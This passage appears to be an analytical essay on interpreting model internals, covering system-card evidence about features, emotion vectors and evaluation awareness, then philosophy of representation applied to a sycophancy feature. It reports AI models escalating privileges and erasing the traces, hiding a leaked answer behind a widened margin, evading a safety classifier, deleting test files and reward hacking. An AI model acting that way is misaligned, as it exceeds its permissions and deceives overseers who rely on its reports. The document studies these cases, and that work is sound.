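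### Two cover-ups

In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to gain privileges it was not supposed to have. It called the plan "sneaky" and designed its workaround to erase itself. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean, an explanation Anthropic calls technically plausible. Features for backdoors and malware were active during the planning, and features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup. The verbaliser's output for the cleanup included "cleanup to avoid detection".

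In the other episode, the model had been told not to read records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it searched too broadly and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the stated margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the margin.

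Anthropic concluded that in these episodes the model represented its action as a rule violation while taking it, and then tried to obscure what it had done. Anthropic reports no steering or ablation for either episode.

### From an active feature to an intention

Neuroscientists call this kind of reasoning reverse inference, because it works backwards from activity in part of the brain to the mental process behind it. Russ Poldrack published an influential critique of it in 2006. *When fixing problems kills personal development* gives the classic example of the anterior cingulate cortex. Early studies had linked this brain region to cognitive conflict, and many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that greater physical or mental effort also activates the region, even without conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes the same criticism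 of brain-scan evidence for a theory of moral judgement, because the regions involved contribute to many processes.

Some researchers concluded that all reverse inference is invalid, but that goes too far. Its strength depends on how exclusively the activity goes with the process. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* expresses this with Bayes' rule, and points out that the starting probability depends on the task. For a feature, with $I$ for an intention to conceal and $A$ for an active concealment feature, the rule can be written as

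$$\frac{P(I \mid A)}{P(\neg I \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid I)}{P(A \mid \neg I)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator reads a transcript and thinks it 50% likely that the model meant to hide something, and that the feature is active in 90% of cases with that intention. If the transcript is full of talk about sneaking and suspicion, the feature might also be active in 60% of similar cases without the intention, so finding it active raises the probability only to 60%. If nothing in the text suggests hiding, that rate might be only 6%, and finding the feature active raises the probability to 94%.

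An active concealment feature could reflect any of three things. The model may be processing text about concealment, as when it reads a spy novel, and an encoding claim is enough to describe that. The model may instead represent its own act as concealment, which requires a state that attributes hiding to the act and that could be mistaken. Or it may intend to conceal, which requires choosing the act because it hides something. Someone who mops up spilled wine to save the carpet may know that this removes the evidence without intending to conceal anything.

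In the permissions episode, the features fit all of these descriptions. The model had already written "sneaky" and was writing the kind of code that malware also uses, so features that track the content of the text would have been active anyway. Even if the features show that the model represented the cleanup as hiding, it may have erased its changes for the reason given in the comment.

The evidence for an intention is stronger in the leaked-answer episode, mainly because of what the model wrote. It reasoned that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A reader could infer from this, without seeing the activations, that the model was managing appearances. A feature for avoiding suspicion adds little evidence, because it would be active on that passage even if it only tracked the passage's meaning.

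A feature's label can easily influence how researchers interpret its activation. When the model wrote that it had seen the answer unintentionally, features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active, and Anthropic inferred that the model saw its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But Anthropic also thinks the leak was an accident, which would make the explanation true. The features may have activated because the explanation had the familiar form of an excuse, or because the model was using a true fact to justify a dishonest answer. Anthropic's evidence for the accident included the absence of concerning features during the search, which is weak support because a feature can stay inactive even when the thing it is supposed to detect is present.

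Anthropic interpreted a third episode more cautiously. A safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these. The episode is therefore better evidence that the activations represented the act's purpose than either cover-up is. But the verbaliser's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check, not a belief that circumventing it was wrong.

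In the card's welfare section, Anthropic reports that features for "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" were active when the model wrote about not wanting to perform contentment. Anthropic says such activations do not obviously indicate anything beyond the literal content of the text. The literal content could also explain many of the activations during the cover-ups.

Two experiments could help show whether the model erased its changes to hide them or to keep things tidy. Researchers could rerun the permissions episode in a setting where nobody will inspect the files but a tidy comparison is still useful. If the model erased its changes just as often, tidiness would be the better explanation. Researchers could also ablate the concealment features in the original setting and count how often the model still erases its changes.

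### Turning up a feature for unsafe code

Anthropic did steer one of the features it found in other misbehaviour. The model had been asked to submit a signed code change but lacked the necessary credentials, so it searched for them in places it was not supposed to look. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. If the feature simply drove the behaviour, turning it up should have increased the searching and turning it down should have reduced it.

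Turning the feature down and turning it up moderately both reduced the searching. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was turned down, but often called the task unsafe and refused to continue when it was turned up. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the misconduct and stronger steering led to refusals.

Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the risky act and a negative judgement of it. On this account, strengthening the feature slightly makes the idea more prominent, while strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. This is plausible, but a refusal could also come from a warning signal that carries no judgement. In either case, the result counts against reading an active "unsafe code" feature as a motive, because the feature could be active whether the model is about to take a risk or decline one.

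### Signs that a model takes itself to be under test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, so Anthropic also looked for recognition that the model did not put into words. It ran the verbaliser at the start of the model's turns in automated behavioural audits, after excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. About 7.6% of turns showed signs that the model thought it was being evaluated, mostly without saying so in its output, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of roughly 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, only seven showed unspoken signs of this.

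The low rate in real work suggests that false alarms are uncommon there, but ordinary coding sessions look much less like tests than the audits do. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes situations. The verbaliser also comes from an earlier version of the same model. It might detect a contrived scenario from information in the activations and describe it as a test, even if the model under study never identified it as one.

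A second instrument, a vector Anthropic made from prompts with and without the statement that the situation was a test, gave only limited support. Anthropic found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results. The card presents four cases that both instruments flagged, but even two weakly related instruments will agree on some transcripts, so these cases provide little evidence of how reliable either is on others.

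The verbaliser and the SAE also gave different results for a model that had deleted a test file after being told not to modify such files. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, though the model never mentioned one in writing. Among the SAE's features, Anthropic found one for self-aware rule breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned such a feature. That could well be right, but the model had been told in its instructions that most of its reward would come from making failing tests pass, so the idea of grading was already in its input.

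Steering provides stronger evidence that such representations affect behaviour. Anthropic subtracted vectors for being tested, for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour in the audits rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Control vectors made from pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect. Disturbing the model therefore does not fully explain the rise, but the rise does not prove that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. The vectors may also represent general wariness, and removing that would make a model more willing to help with misuse whether or not it suspected a test.

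Anthropic had done similar work on earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, covers the model's suspicions during training that it was being evaluated, and audits in which its representations of evaluation awareness were inhibited. Anthropic describes the modest increases in misbehaviour for Mythos Preview as in line with those earlier results.

### The emotion vectors

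The emotion vectors come from a separate Anthropic study, "Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model", which Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026. The model they studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, on 100 topics. It was instructed not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls the study the strongest current evidence on emotion concepts in language models. Related emotions have similar vectors, and the main axes along which the vectors vary roughly match how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and its rates of misconduct, including blackmail and reward hacking. These findings show much more than a list of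 texts on which a direction is active would.

Part of the evidence can be obtained without a language model, however. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran a version of the decoding test on static word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every context. He averaged these vectors over the words of stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. The averages identified the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. A story about grief uses words associated with grief even if the word "grief" never appears.

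This null model applies to the decoding results, but not to the steering results or to Sofroniew and colleagues' graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Barenholtz expects the steering results and graded scenarios to provide the best evidence about the model itself.

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that emotion concepts produce, and do not claim that the model feels anything. They found that the vectors track the currently relevant emotion, not a lasting mood, and that the same vectors apply to fictional characters, users and the model. They acknowledge that details of the stories may partly confound the vectors.

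Steering Mythos Preview towards the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. These results seem to conflict with another finding, that activation along the "desperate" vector rose when the model repeatedly failed at a task, sometimes before reward hacking. In one example, the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" activation fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

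### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) sets out two explanations for these results. On the functional-emotions hypothesis, the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. On the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents the structure of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. On this second view, an emotion vector captures part of that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language, but the vector is not the cause of the behaviour.

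A small example shows why most of the experiments can't distinguish these. Let $c$ be a direction for "few options left" and $k$ a direction for "hiding a known violation", at right angles to each other and each of length one. Suppose the vector for desperation is

$$e = 0.6\,c + 0.8\,g,$$

where $g$ is at right angles to both. If the model's activation vector is $h = a\,c + b\,k$, the emotion probe reads

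$$e \cdot h = 0.6\,a.$$

The probe's reading rises as options run out, as it would if the model had a state of desperation. Steering with $e$ also works, because each unit of $e$ adds 0.6 along $c$. But the reading does not depend on $b$, so the probe would not detect the hiding, no matter how strongly the model represented it.

Peiris argues that the situational hypothesis explains the results more simply. Steering towards paranoia, an emotion, or perfectionism, a personality trait, made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, perhaps because both put it in a context that calls for care. On this hypothesis, the rise and fall of "desperate" would reflect how many options were available, and satisfaction with a wrong proof would reflect the context of presenting finished work. She also notes that steering towards desperation in Sonnet 4.5 increased reward hacking without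 making the model's writing sound desperate.

These arguments are suggestive but not decisive. People are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and desperate people can write calmly. Different emotions can also have different effects, so calm could encourage careless deletion while desperation encourages cheating. Peiris replies that this flexibility makes the functional-emotions hypothesis hard to falsify. Her own hypothesis has the same problem, because researchers can describe a situation afterwards to fit nearly any result. When discussing remedies, she also writes that steering with desperation changed the output's style but not the behaviour, which contradicts her earlier account of the same experiment.

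### Both instruments on the same episodes

Her proposed test starts from a gap in the system card, which does not report emotion vectors and SAE features together for either the cover-ups or the task failures.

| Behaviour | SAE features | Verbaliser | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive or overeager actions | Reported | Reported | Reported, with steering |
| Cover-up of the permissions workaround | Reported | Reported | Not reported |
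| Cover-up of the leaked answer | Reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Reward hacking after repeated failure | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |

Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the two cover-ups. If the probe readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors can't measure the part of the model's state that matters for safety. If the readings change along with the features, the emotional interpretation remains viable. She thinks Anthropic may already have the results, since it used both the probes and the features when the model answered questions about its own circumstances.

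The permissions episode is especially useful because the verbaliser's output changed from excitement during the planning to purely strategic language during the cleanup. Peiris predicts that functional emotions would persist through both phases, while under the situational hypothesis the emotion readings would fade during the concealment. The first prediction doesn't follow, because Sofroniew and colleagues describe their emotion vectors as tracking the present moment, so they would also expect the excitement to end with the planning.

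A flat reading would also not settle whether desperation drives reward hacking, because some of the model's behaviour could depend on functional emotions even if not all of it does. The test is therefore better for checking whether an emotion-based monitor would catch concealment than for deciding between the hypotheses.

Peiris also suggests comparing directions, which needs no new episodes. The emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. That figure doesn't show how much all 171 emotion vectors would account for together. For a concealment feature, it would be more informative to measure the share of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by all 171 vectors and compare it with the share for random directions.

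Her last check on existing episodes is to run the SAE on the task failures and see whether reward-hacking features activate before the desperation vector rises. If they activate first or at the same time, she would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. Timing alone can't establish this, because a state can contribute to a decision that the model is already considering. Researchers would learn more by holding the desperation vector at its ordinary level while the model runs out of options, and counting how often it still cheats. They could also build vectors for the situations Peiris lists, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions, and test whether the situation vectors or the emotion vectors better predict misconduct in episodes not used to build either set.

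## From a sycophancy feature to the concept of sycophancy, and to understanding

We can ask what an SAE feature with an everyday label represents, just as we can ask whether a direction stands for desperation or for a shortage of options. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet "sycophantic praise". The texts that activate it most strongly include dialogue in which one character flatters another. When the team set the feature to several times its maximum activation, the model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

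A sycophancy feature does not by itself show that the model has the concept of sycophancy. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system can be sycophantic without activating that concept, or even having it. A four-year-old may praise her grandmother's hat to get a biscuit without knowing what flattery is. Sycophancy looks to Chalmers more like a disposition or character trait than a concept.

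### Text, trait or concept

Chalmers describes the feature as active when the model is being sycophantic. But the evidence for this label includes texts in which other people flatter and the model only reads. The feature could therefore track flattery in the text, whoever it comes from. It could instead reflect a trait of the model, in which case it should be active only when the model itself flatters. Or it could represent the concept of sycophancy, in which case it should be active whenever the model is dealing with that idea.

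| What the model is doing | Tracks flattery in the text | Reflects the model's own flattery | Carries the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a play in which a courtier flatters a king | Active | Inactive | Probably active |
| Praising a user's weak poem | Active | Active | Possibly inactive |
| Reading an essay on why leaders should distrust flatterers | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The "possibly inactive" entry in the table reflects Chalmers's point. The essay would be the most useful test because it discusses sycophancy without being sycophantic.

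In the steering experiments, turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge. If the praise feature carried a concept in the same way, we might expect turning it up to make the model talk about sycophancy. Instead, the model flattered the user. That fits a feature for flattering text, or for a tendency to flatter, somewhat better than it fits a concept. But Chalmers allows that a concept could be active in such cases as part of a goal, if the model has something like the explicit aim of being sycophantic. The published results do not settle which reading is correct.

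He prefers the neutral word "feature" because the units may be of many kinds. Some may correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda, some to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, and some to attitudes, such as the model's uncertainty. Others may correspond to information that is useful to the model but hard to interpret.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three widely accepted conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform a task, and if the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

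The information criterion has a mathematical form. Let $Z$ be the property, here whether a text is sycophantic, and let $h$ be the activations. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L.$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. $L$ is the average loss of a probe on new examples, which can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half of the texts are sycophantic, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so if a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about $Z$.

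A state can meet this criterion for sycophancy while tracking something else. Suppose half of the texts contain effusive praise, and the labels "effusive" and "sycophantic" agree on 95% of texts. A state that tracks effusive praise perfectly, and nothing else, still carries about 0.71 bits of information about sycophancy.

To test whether the model uses the information about sycophancy, Harding would remove that information from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model does worse at the task. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so she proposes removing it so that no plausible probe can recover it. The plausible probes could be, for example, all accurate linear probes that are no larger than necessary. If two properties agree on 95% of texts, it would be hard to remove one without affecting the other.

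The result also depends on the task. Removing the information should worsen predictions of what a flatterer says next, but it might improve replies when the task is to give writers honest feedback. Harding accepts this dependence and defines representation relative to a task.

Her example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. On her account, an activation vector is incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. For the sycophancy feature, we would need a case in which the model treats sincere praise as flattery and makes an error as a result.

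### Can a representation be unable to misrepresent?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third criterion. He proposes four conditions that are together enough for representation: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. "Robust" means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. For sycophancy, this would require that changing the state alters how the model handles flattery in many settings, including ones without compliments, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Producing compliments after steering would not be enough.

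Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. Yetman objects that neither explains these outcomes on its own. For example, a driver who holds a correct map of Toronto upside down will go the wrong way, while a map that is right only about the highways works perfectly for a driver who uses only highways. He adds that knowledge is a representational state, even though nobody can know something false.

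The maps are good counterexamples to a simple link between accuracy and success. But the second map depends on the possibility of error, because it can't be wrong about most of Toronto unless it represents Toronto as being a certain way. Yetman has shown that researchers can call something a representation without first finding a failure, but not that a state could represent sycophancy if nothing would count as misrepresenting it. His reason for dropping task-relativity is stronger. A map of Toronto helps explain trips between any two points in the city, and a representation of sycophancy should help explain more than one kind of reply.

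### Information, usability and use

Researchers in different fields use the word "representation" to make claims of different strength. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these claims into three levels, without treating the later levels as more correct.

At the least demanding level, a state represents anything it carries information about. The sycophancy feature would easily count as representing sycophancy, but it would also represent effusive praise and probably exclamation marks. Baker and colleagues note that at this level there is no single answer to what a state represents and no way to identify a misrepresentation.

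At the next level, the information must be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. Researchers often treat information as usable if a linear probe can decode it. An SAE's encoder is a linear step followed by a threshold, so whatever the feature tracks is probably in a usable format.

This level allows for error, but only relative to an assumption about the task. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a face-sensitive area of the brain responds to outlets just as it does to faces. At the first level, the area correctly represents "a face or something that looks like one". But if we assume its task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. Similarly, a response to sincere praise is an error if we assume a language model's task is to detect insincerity, but not if we assume the task is to predict enthusiastic prose.

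The most demanding level requires evidence from interventions, such as ablation, that the model actually uses the feature. Researchers can then trace a particular failure to the state that caused it, but they may still not know what that state represents. Scientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers the snap at prey, and they still disagree about whether it represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Researchers could similarly disagree about what the sycophancy feature represents, even if ablating it changed a model's replies.

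### Content from function and from structure

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces this difficulty to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and in poor light a horse sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if that is what the state represents, the person made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. More data on what activates the state can't solve it, because every error becomes one more thing the state correlates with.

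According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In the classical versions, that function comes from evolution. If a state was preserved because it helped animals deal with dogs, then it is in error when a horse triggers it. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman is a problem for the classical versions because he has no history, so his states would have no content. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback. Language models also learn from feedback, so on Shea's view their states can have functions.

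This makes the training history part of the evidence. While a model learns to predict text, a state that responds to flattery is useful because it helps predict what comes next, such as a request for a favour. Later training often rewards replies that people rate highly. If raters enjoyed flattery, the state may also have acquired the function of producing it. Harding notes that the different stages of training complicate any account of what a state is for. An investigator would need to know which stage shaped the feature, which later parts of the model use it, and what they use it for. Two networks with identical weights could even differ in content if one of them had come about by chance, and analysing activations alone would not reveal the difference.

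Content might instead come from structure. A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 colour codes from one part of the spectrum, along with their names, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. The researchers then rotated the whole scheme, so that every colour had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%.

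Yetman concludes that the model had learned the structure of the colour space. The rotation also shows that the relations alone don't determine which point stands for red, because the same relations fit both the ordinary names and the rotated ones.

One decoder direction has no comparable structure. A structural account would require checking whether the relations between the model's states for praise, sincerity, bribery, gratitude and power match the relations between the things themselves. For example, sycophancy might lie closer to bribery than to gratitude. Finding the same arrangement in several models would not establish what the states represent either. Landau and Keren argue that similar geometry shows only that models organise their inputs in similar ways. They cite a study in which many apparent similarities between models disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which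 become more common as models grow.

### Three labels for the same activations

The disjunction problem arises here because the feature's activations may fit "sycophancy", "effusive praise" and "text that readers call sycophantic" equally well. The three usually occur together in ordinary text, so distinguishing them requires unusual cases in which they don't.

| Text | Sycophancy | Effusive praise | Readers call it sycophantic |
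|---|---|---|---|
| A critic raves sincerely about a fine novel | No | Yes | No |
| An aide backs his boss's wrong figures to win favour | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fan's sincere letter sounds like flattery | No | Yes | Yes |
| An heir's small, calculated compliments to a rich aunt fool every reader | Yes | No | No |

Running the model on many such texts would show which label fits best. But if the feature is active on the fan's letter, we still face Fodor's question of whether the model represents sycophancy and has made a mistake, or represents effusive praise and is right.

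Researchers could distinguish these by testing how the model responds to further information. Suppose the letter is followed by the fan's diary, which shows that she meant every word, and then by a note that the letter's readers never saw the diary and still call her a flatterer. The model processes text from left to right, so this later information can't change its activations on the letter itself. Researchers would have to measure the feature when the letter is mentioned again later in the text.

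If the state is about sycophancy, the diary should lower its activation, and the model should stop predicting that the fan will ask for a favour. The model would then be treating its earlier classification as an error. If the state is about effusive praise, its activation should not change, because the letter is as effusive as before. A state about readers' opinions should also stay active, since those opinions haven't changed. In a second version of the story, the readers see the diary and withdraw the charge. This should lower the activation of a state about their opinions but not of one about effusive praise.

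Researchers could also intervene by running the model on the critic's sincere review and setting the feature to a level that it reaches on real flattery. If later layers use the resulting state to represent sycophancy, the model should be more likely to write that the critic wants something from the novelist. If they use it to represent effusive praise, the model should write more superlatives. If they use it to represent readers' opinions, the model should be more likely to write that other reviewers will sneer.

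A negative result would need careful interpretation. If the feature stays active after the diary, another state in the model may represent the fan's sincerity, or the model may have failed to connect the diary with the letter. A positive result wouldn't rule out every other concept the feature could represent, such as "insincere praise of someone powerful". Still, a state that changes with information about motives is a much better candidate for the concept of sycophancy than one that depends on the wording.

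### The case for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) are more optimistic about what interpretability research has already found. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they argue against the view that language models rely only on surface statistics about which words follow which. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and distinguish three tiers of this kind of understanding.

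At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects the different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge may appear in text by name, as an orange bridge in San Francisco, or in Korean. A model that treats these descriptions alike can predict what comes next more accurately, so training favors a single internal representation for them all. Beckmann and Queloz call such representations features, but they mean model variables, and their example is the SAE feature for the bridge.

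They also explain how a model could use these variables. When it processes the word "bridge", attention can bring in information from the earlier words "Golden Gate". Multilayer perceptrons, which are layers that process each token separately, can then combine the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. The same layers can add facts that belong to a concept, such as that a cat is a furry mammal. These links matter to the argument because, according to a long philosophical tradition, nobody grasps the concept of a bachelor without connecting it to being a man and being unmarried.

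The middle tier is understanding the state of the world, which requires links that hold but could have been otherwise, such as the link between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco. A multilayer perceptron can store such a fact in its weights by turning a vector along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction into one with a large component along "in San Francisco". Intervention experiments support the view that multilayer perceptrons play a large part in recalling facts.

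A model can also keep track of a changing situation. The model trained on Othello games receives only lists of moves, yet linear probes can read the board position from its activations. When researchers changed the state of a square in the activations, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Yetman argues that memorising games can't explain the model's success, because a version trained without a quarter of the possible games still made legal moves 99.98% of the time.

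The highest level is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

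The researchers who took the network apart found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. It adds $a$ and $b$ by combining two rotations, and then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close it comes to the result:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Each $k$ is a different speed of rotation, and the network uses five. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13, which gives a cosine of 1 at every speed. With $k = 1$ alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998. A faster rotation, say $k = 20$, gives 14 only 0.44, but it gives the wrong answer 19 a score of 0.93. Only 13 scores high at every speed, so it has the highest total when the scores are added.

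The researchers tracked the growth of this circuit by ablating it and, separately, ablating everything else. It formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy jumped as training removed those answers. This required a penalty on large weights, which discouraged memorising.

Beckmann and Queloz also describe a circuit in larger models that completes repeated sequences. After "Michael Jordan" has appeared once, the circuit leads the model to predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael". It works for any pair of words, even random ones. They count this as a general procedure, but not yet as grasping a principle that connects facts.

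For sycophancy, the lowest tier would require one variable that covers a courtier's compliments, an aide's false agreement and a chatbot's praise for a weak poem, with links to insincerity and wanting favour. The middle tier would require tracking who is flattering whom as a story develops. The top tier would require something like the principle that praise from someone who would praise anything is no evidence of quality.

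### How much depends on the features

The evidence for the three tiers depends on SAEs to very different degrees. The Othello result came from probes and interventions, and the addition circuit came from directly studying the network's weights and activations. Both findings would hold even if every SAE feature turned out to be an artefact. But some of the circuits found in large commercial models depend on learned dictionaries related to SAEs, and the best-known example of conceptual understanding is an SAE feature.

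Beckmann and Queloz require the model itself to connect the different descriptions of the bridge and to use the result, so the existence of that feature is not enough. The bridge feature's response to photographs and other languages is good evidence that the model connects them, because an SAE's encoder is too simple to match a picture with a Russian sentence unless their activations already have something in common.

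This doesn't show that the common element is a single variable for the bridge. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg think the feature may be a compound that includes a variable for the San Francisco area. The model could then connect the descriptions through several broader variables, and no single direction would be its concept of the bridge. That would contradict the claim about a single unifying representation, but the model would still connect the descriptions.

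The evidence that the model uses the feature is weaker. Steering confirms that the feature has causal effects, as Beckmann and Queloz say. But they also write that the model uses the activation pattern to produce better outputs, and an experiment at ten times the feature's maximum activation can't show that. In a note, they acknowledge that researchers still debate whether SAEs find a model's genuine variables, and they mention absorption, splitting and statistical artefacts. They reply that researchers are already proposing solutions, which is a reason for optimism about later SAEs but doesn't strengthen the evidence from this one. They also treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may prove false.

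There is also a gap between their lowest tier and possession of a concept. A state that unites many descriptions could unite all effusive praise, sincere or insincere. Counting the descriptions it covers won't tell us whether it is a faulty concept of sycophancy or a good concept of praise, which is the question of content again.

Beckmann and Queloz's most important qualification is that large models rarely solve a problem with a single rule, and instead use what they call parallel mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. Even the Othello model seems to represent the board using many local rules, some of which apply only to particular squares. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such understanding is very unlike ours, since people can't keep a thousand rules in mind and so have to look for simple principles.

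They don't think this disqualifies the models, and for familiar cases they may be right. But it is a problem when the mechanisms disagree. In work they cite, a model had a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the argument's content could override it. A model might likewise recognise insincere motives reliably and still call a letter sycophantic because it contains too many superlatives. A feature that tracked those motives well would then not reliably predict the model's verdict.

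### Inference, generalisation and links between concepts

Even if one feature passed every test so far, and the model used it for sycophancy and corrected it when it was wrong, that would not be enough for the model to possess the concept, because concepts have to combine. "The aide flatters the minister" and "the minister flatters the aide" could activate the same features for aide, minister and flattery, regardless of who flatters whom. Chalmers gives the example of "kill" and "humans", which are both active whether a system represents the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to.

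He cites work by Feng and colleagues on one way models may combine concepts. They trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another to match names with countries, so that they could read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The vectors for things that belong together share values in a special part of the activation space. An SAE's list of active features would not normally include this information. It also would not show whether the model accepts that the aide is a flatterer, supposes it for the sake of argument, or aims to flatter somebody itself.

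The next requirement is inference. A model that has the concept should conclude that the aide's flattery is weak evidence of the quality of the minister's speech, that the compliments will probably stop if the minister loses office, and that an honest colleague's opinion would be better evidence. It should draw these conclusions even when the text never uses the word "flattery", and withdraw them when it learns that the aide was sincere.

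Understanding also requires the model to apply the concept to unfamiliar forms of sycophancy. For example, junior staff in an office might deliberately lose at chess to the director. Nobody praises anyone, so a detector of effusive praise would find nothing. A model that understands sycophancy should recognise what the staff are doing and infer that the director now overrates his chess. It should also be able to explain why a beginner who loses honestly isn't flattering him. These answers draw on the model's representations of chess, ambition, evidence and power as well as flattery.

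Features could help explain such answers. If the sycophancy feature is active on the chess story, and ablating it stops the model from inferring that the director overrates himself, the feature plays a part in applying the concept to a new case. But the inference also needs the model's information about how people judge their own skill. If researchers removed that information and left the sycophancy feature untouched, the model might still label the staff as flatterers but be unable to say what harm they were doing.

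## How to sum up feature studies: the toxic persona feature

Anyone who summarises a feature study has to decide which grade of claim its evidence supports. OpenAI's 2025 study of a feature labelled "toxic persona" is a good case to practise on because it combines labelling, detection and steering in both directions, and other researchers have followed it up.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for features that could explain the change.

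### How OpenAI found the feature

The team reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, a subtly wrong answer and an obviously wrong answer. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice told them to rob a bank. A GPT-4o grader rated each model's answers to 44 test questions, and the misalignment score is the share it labeled malicious, illegal or unethical.

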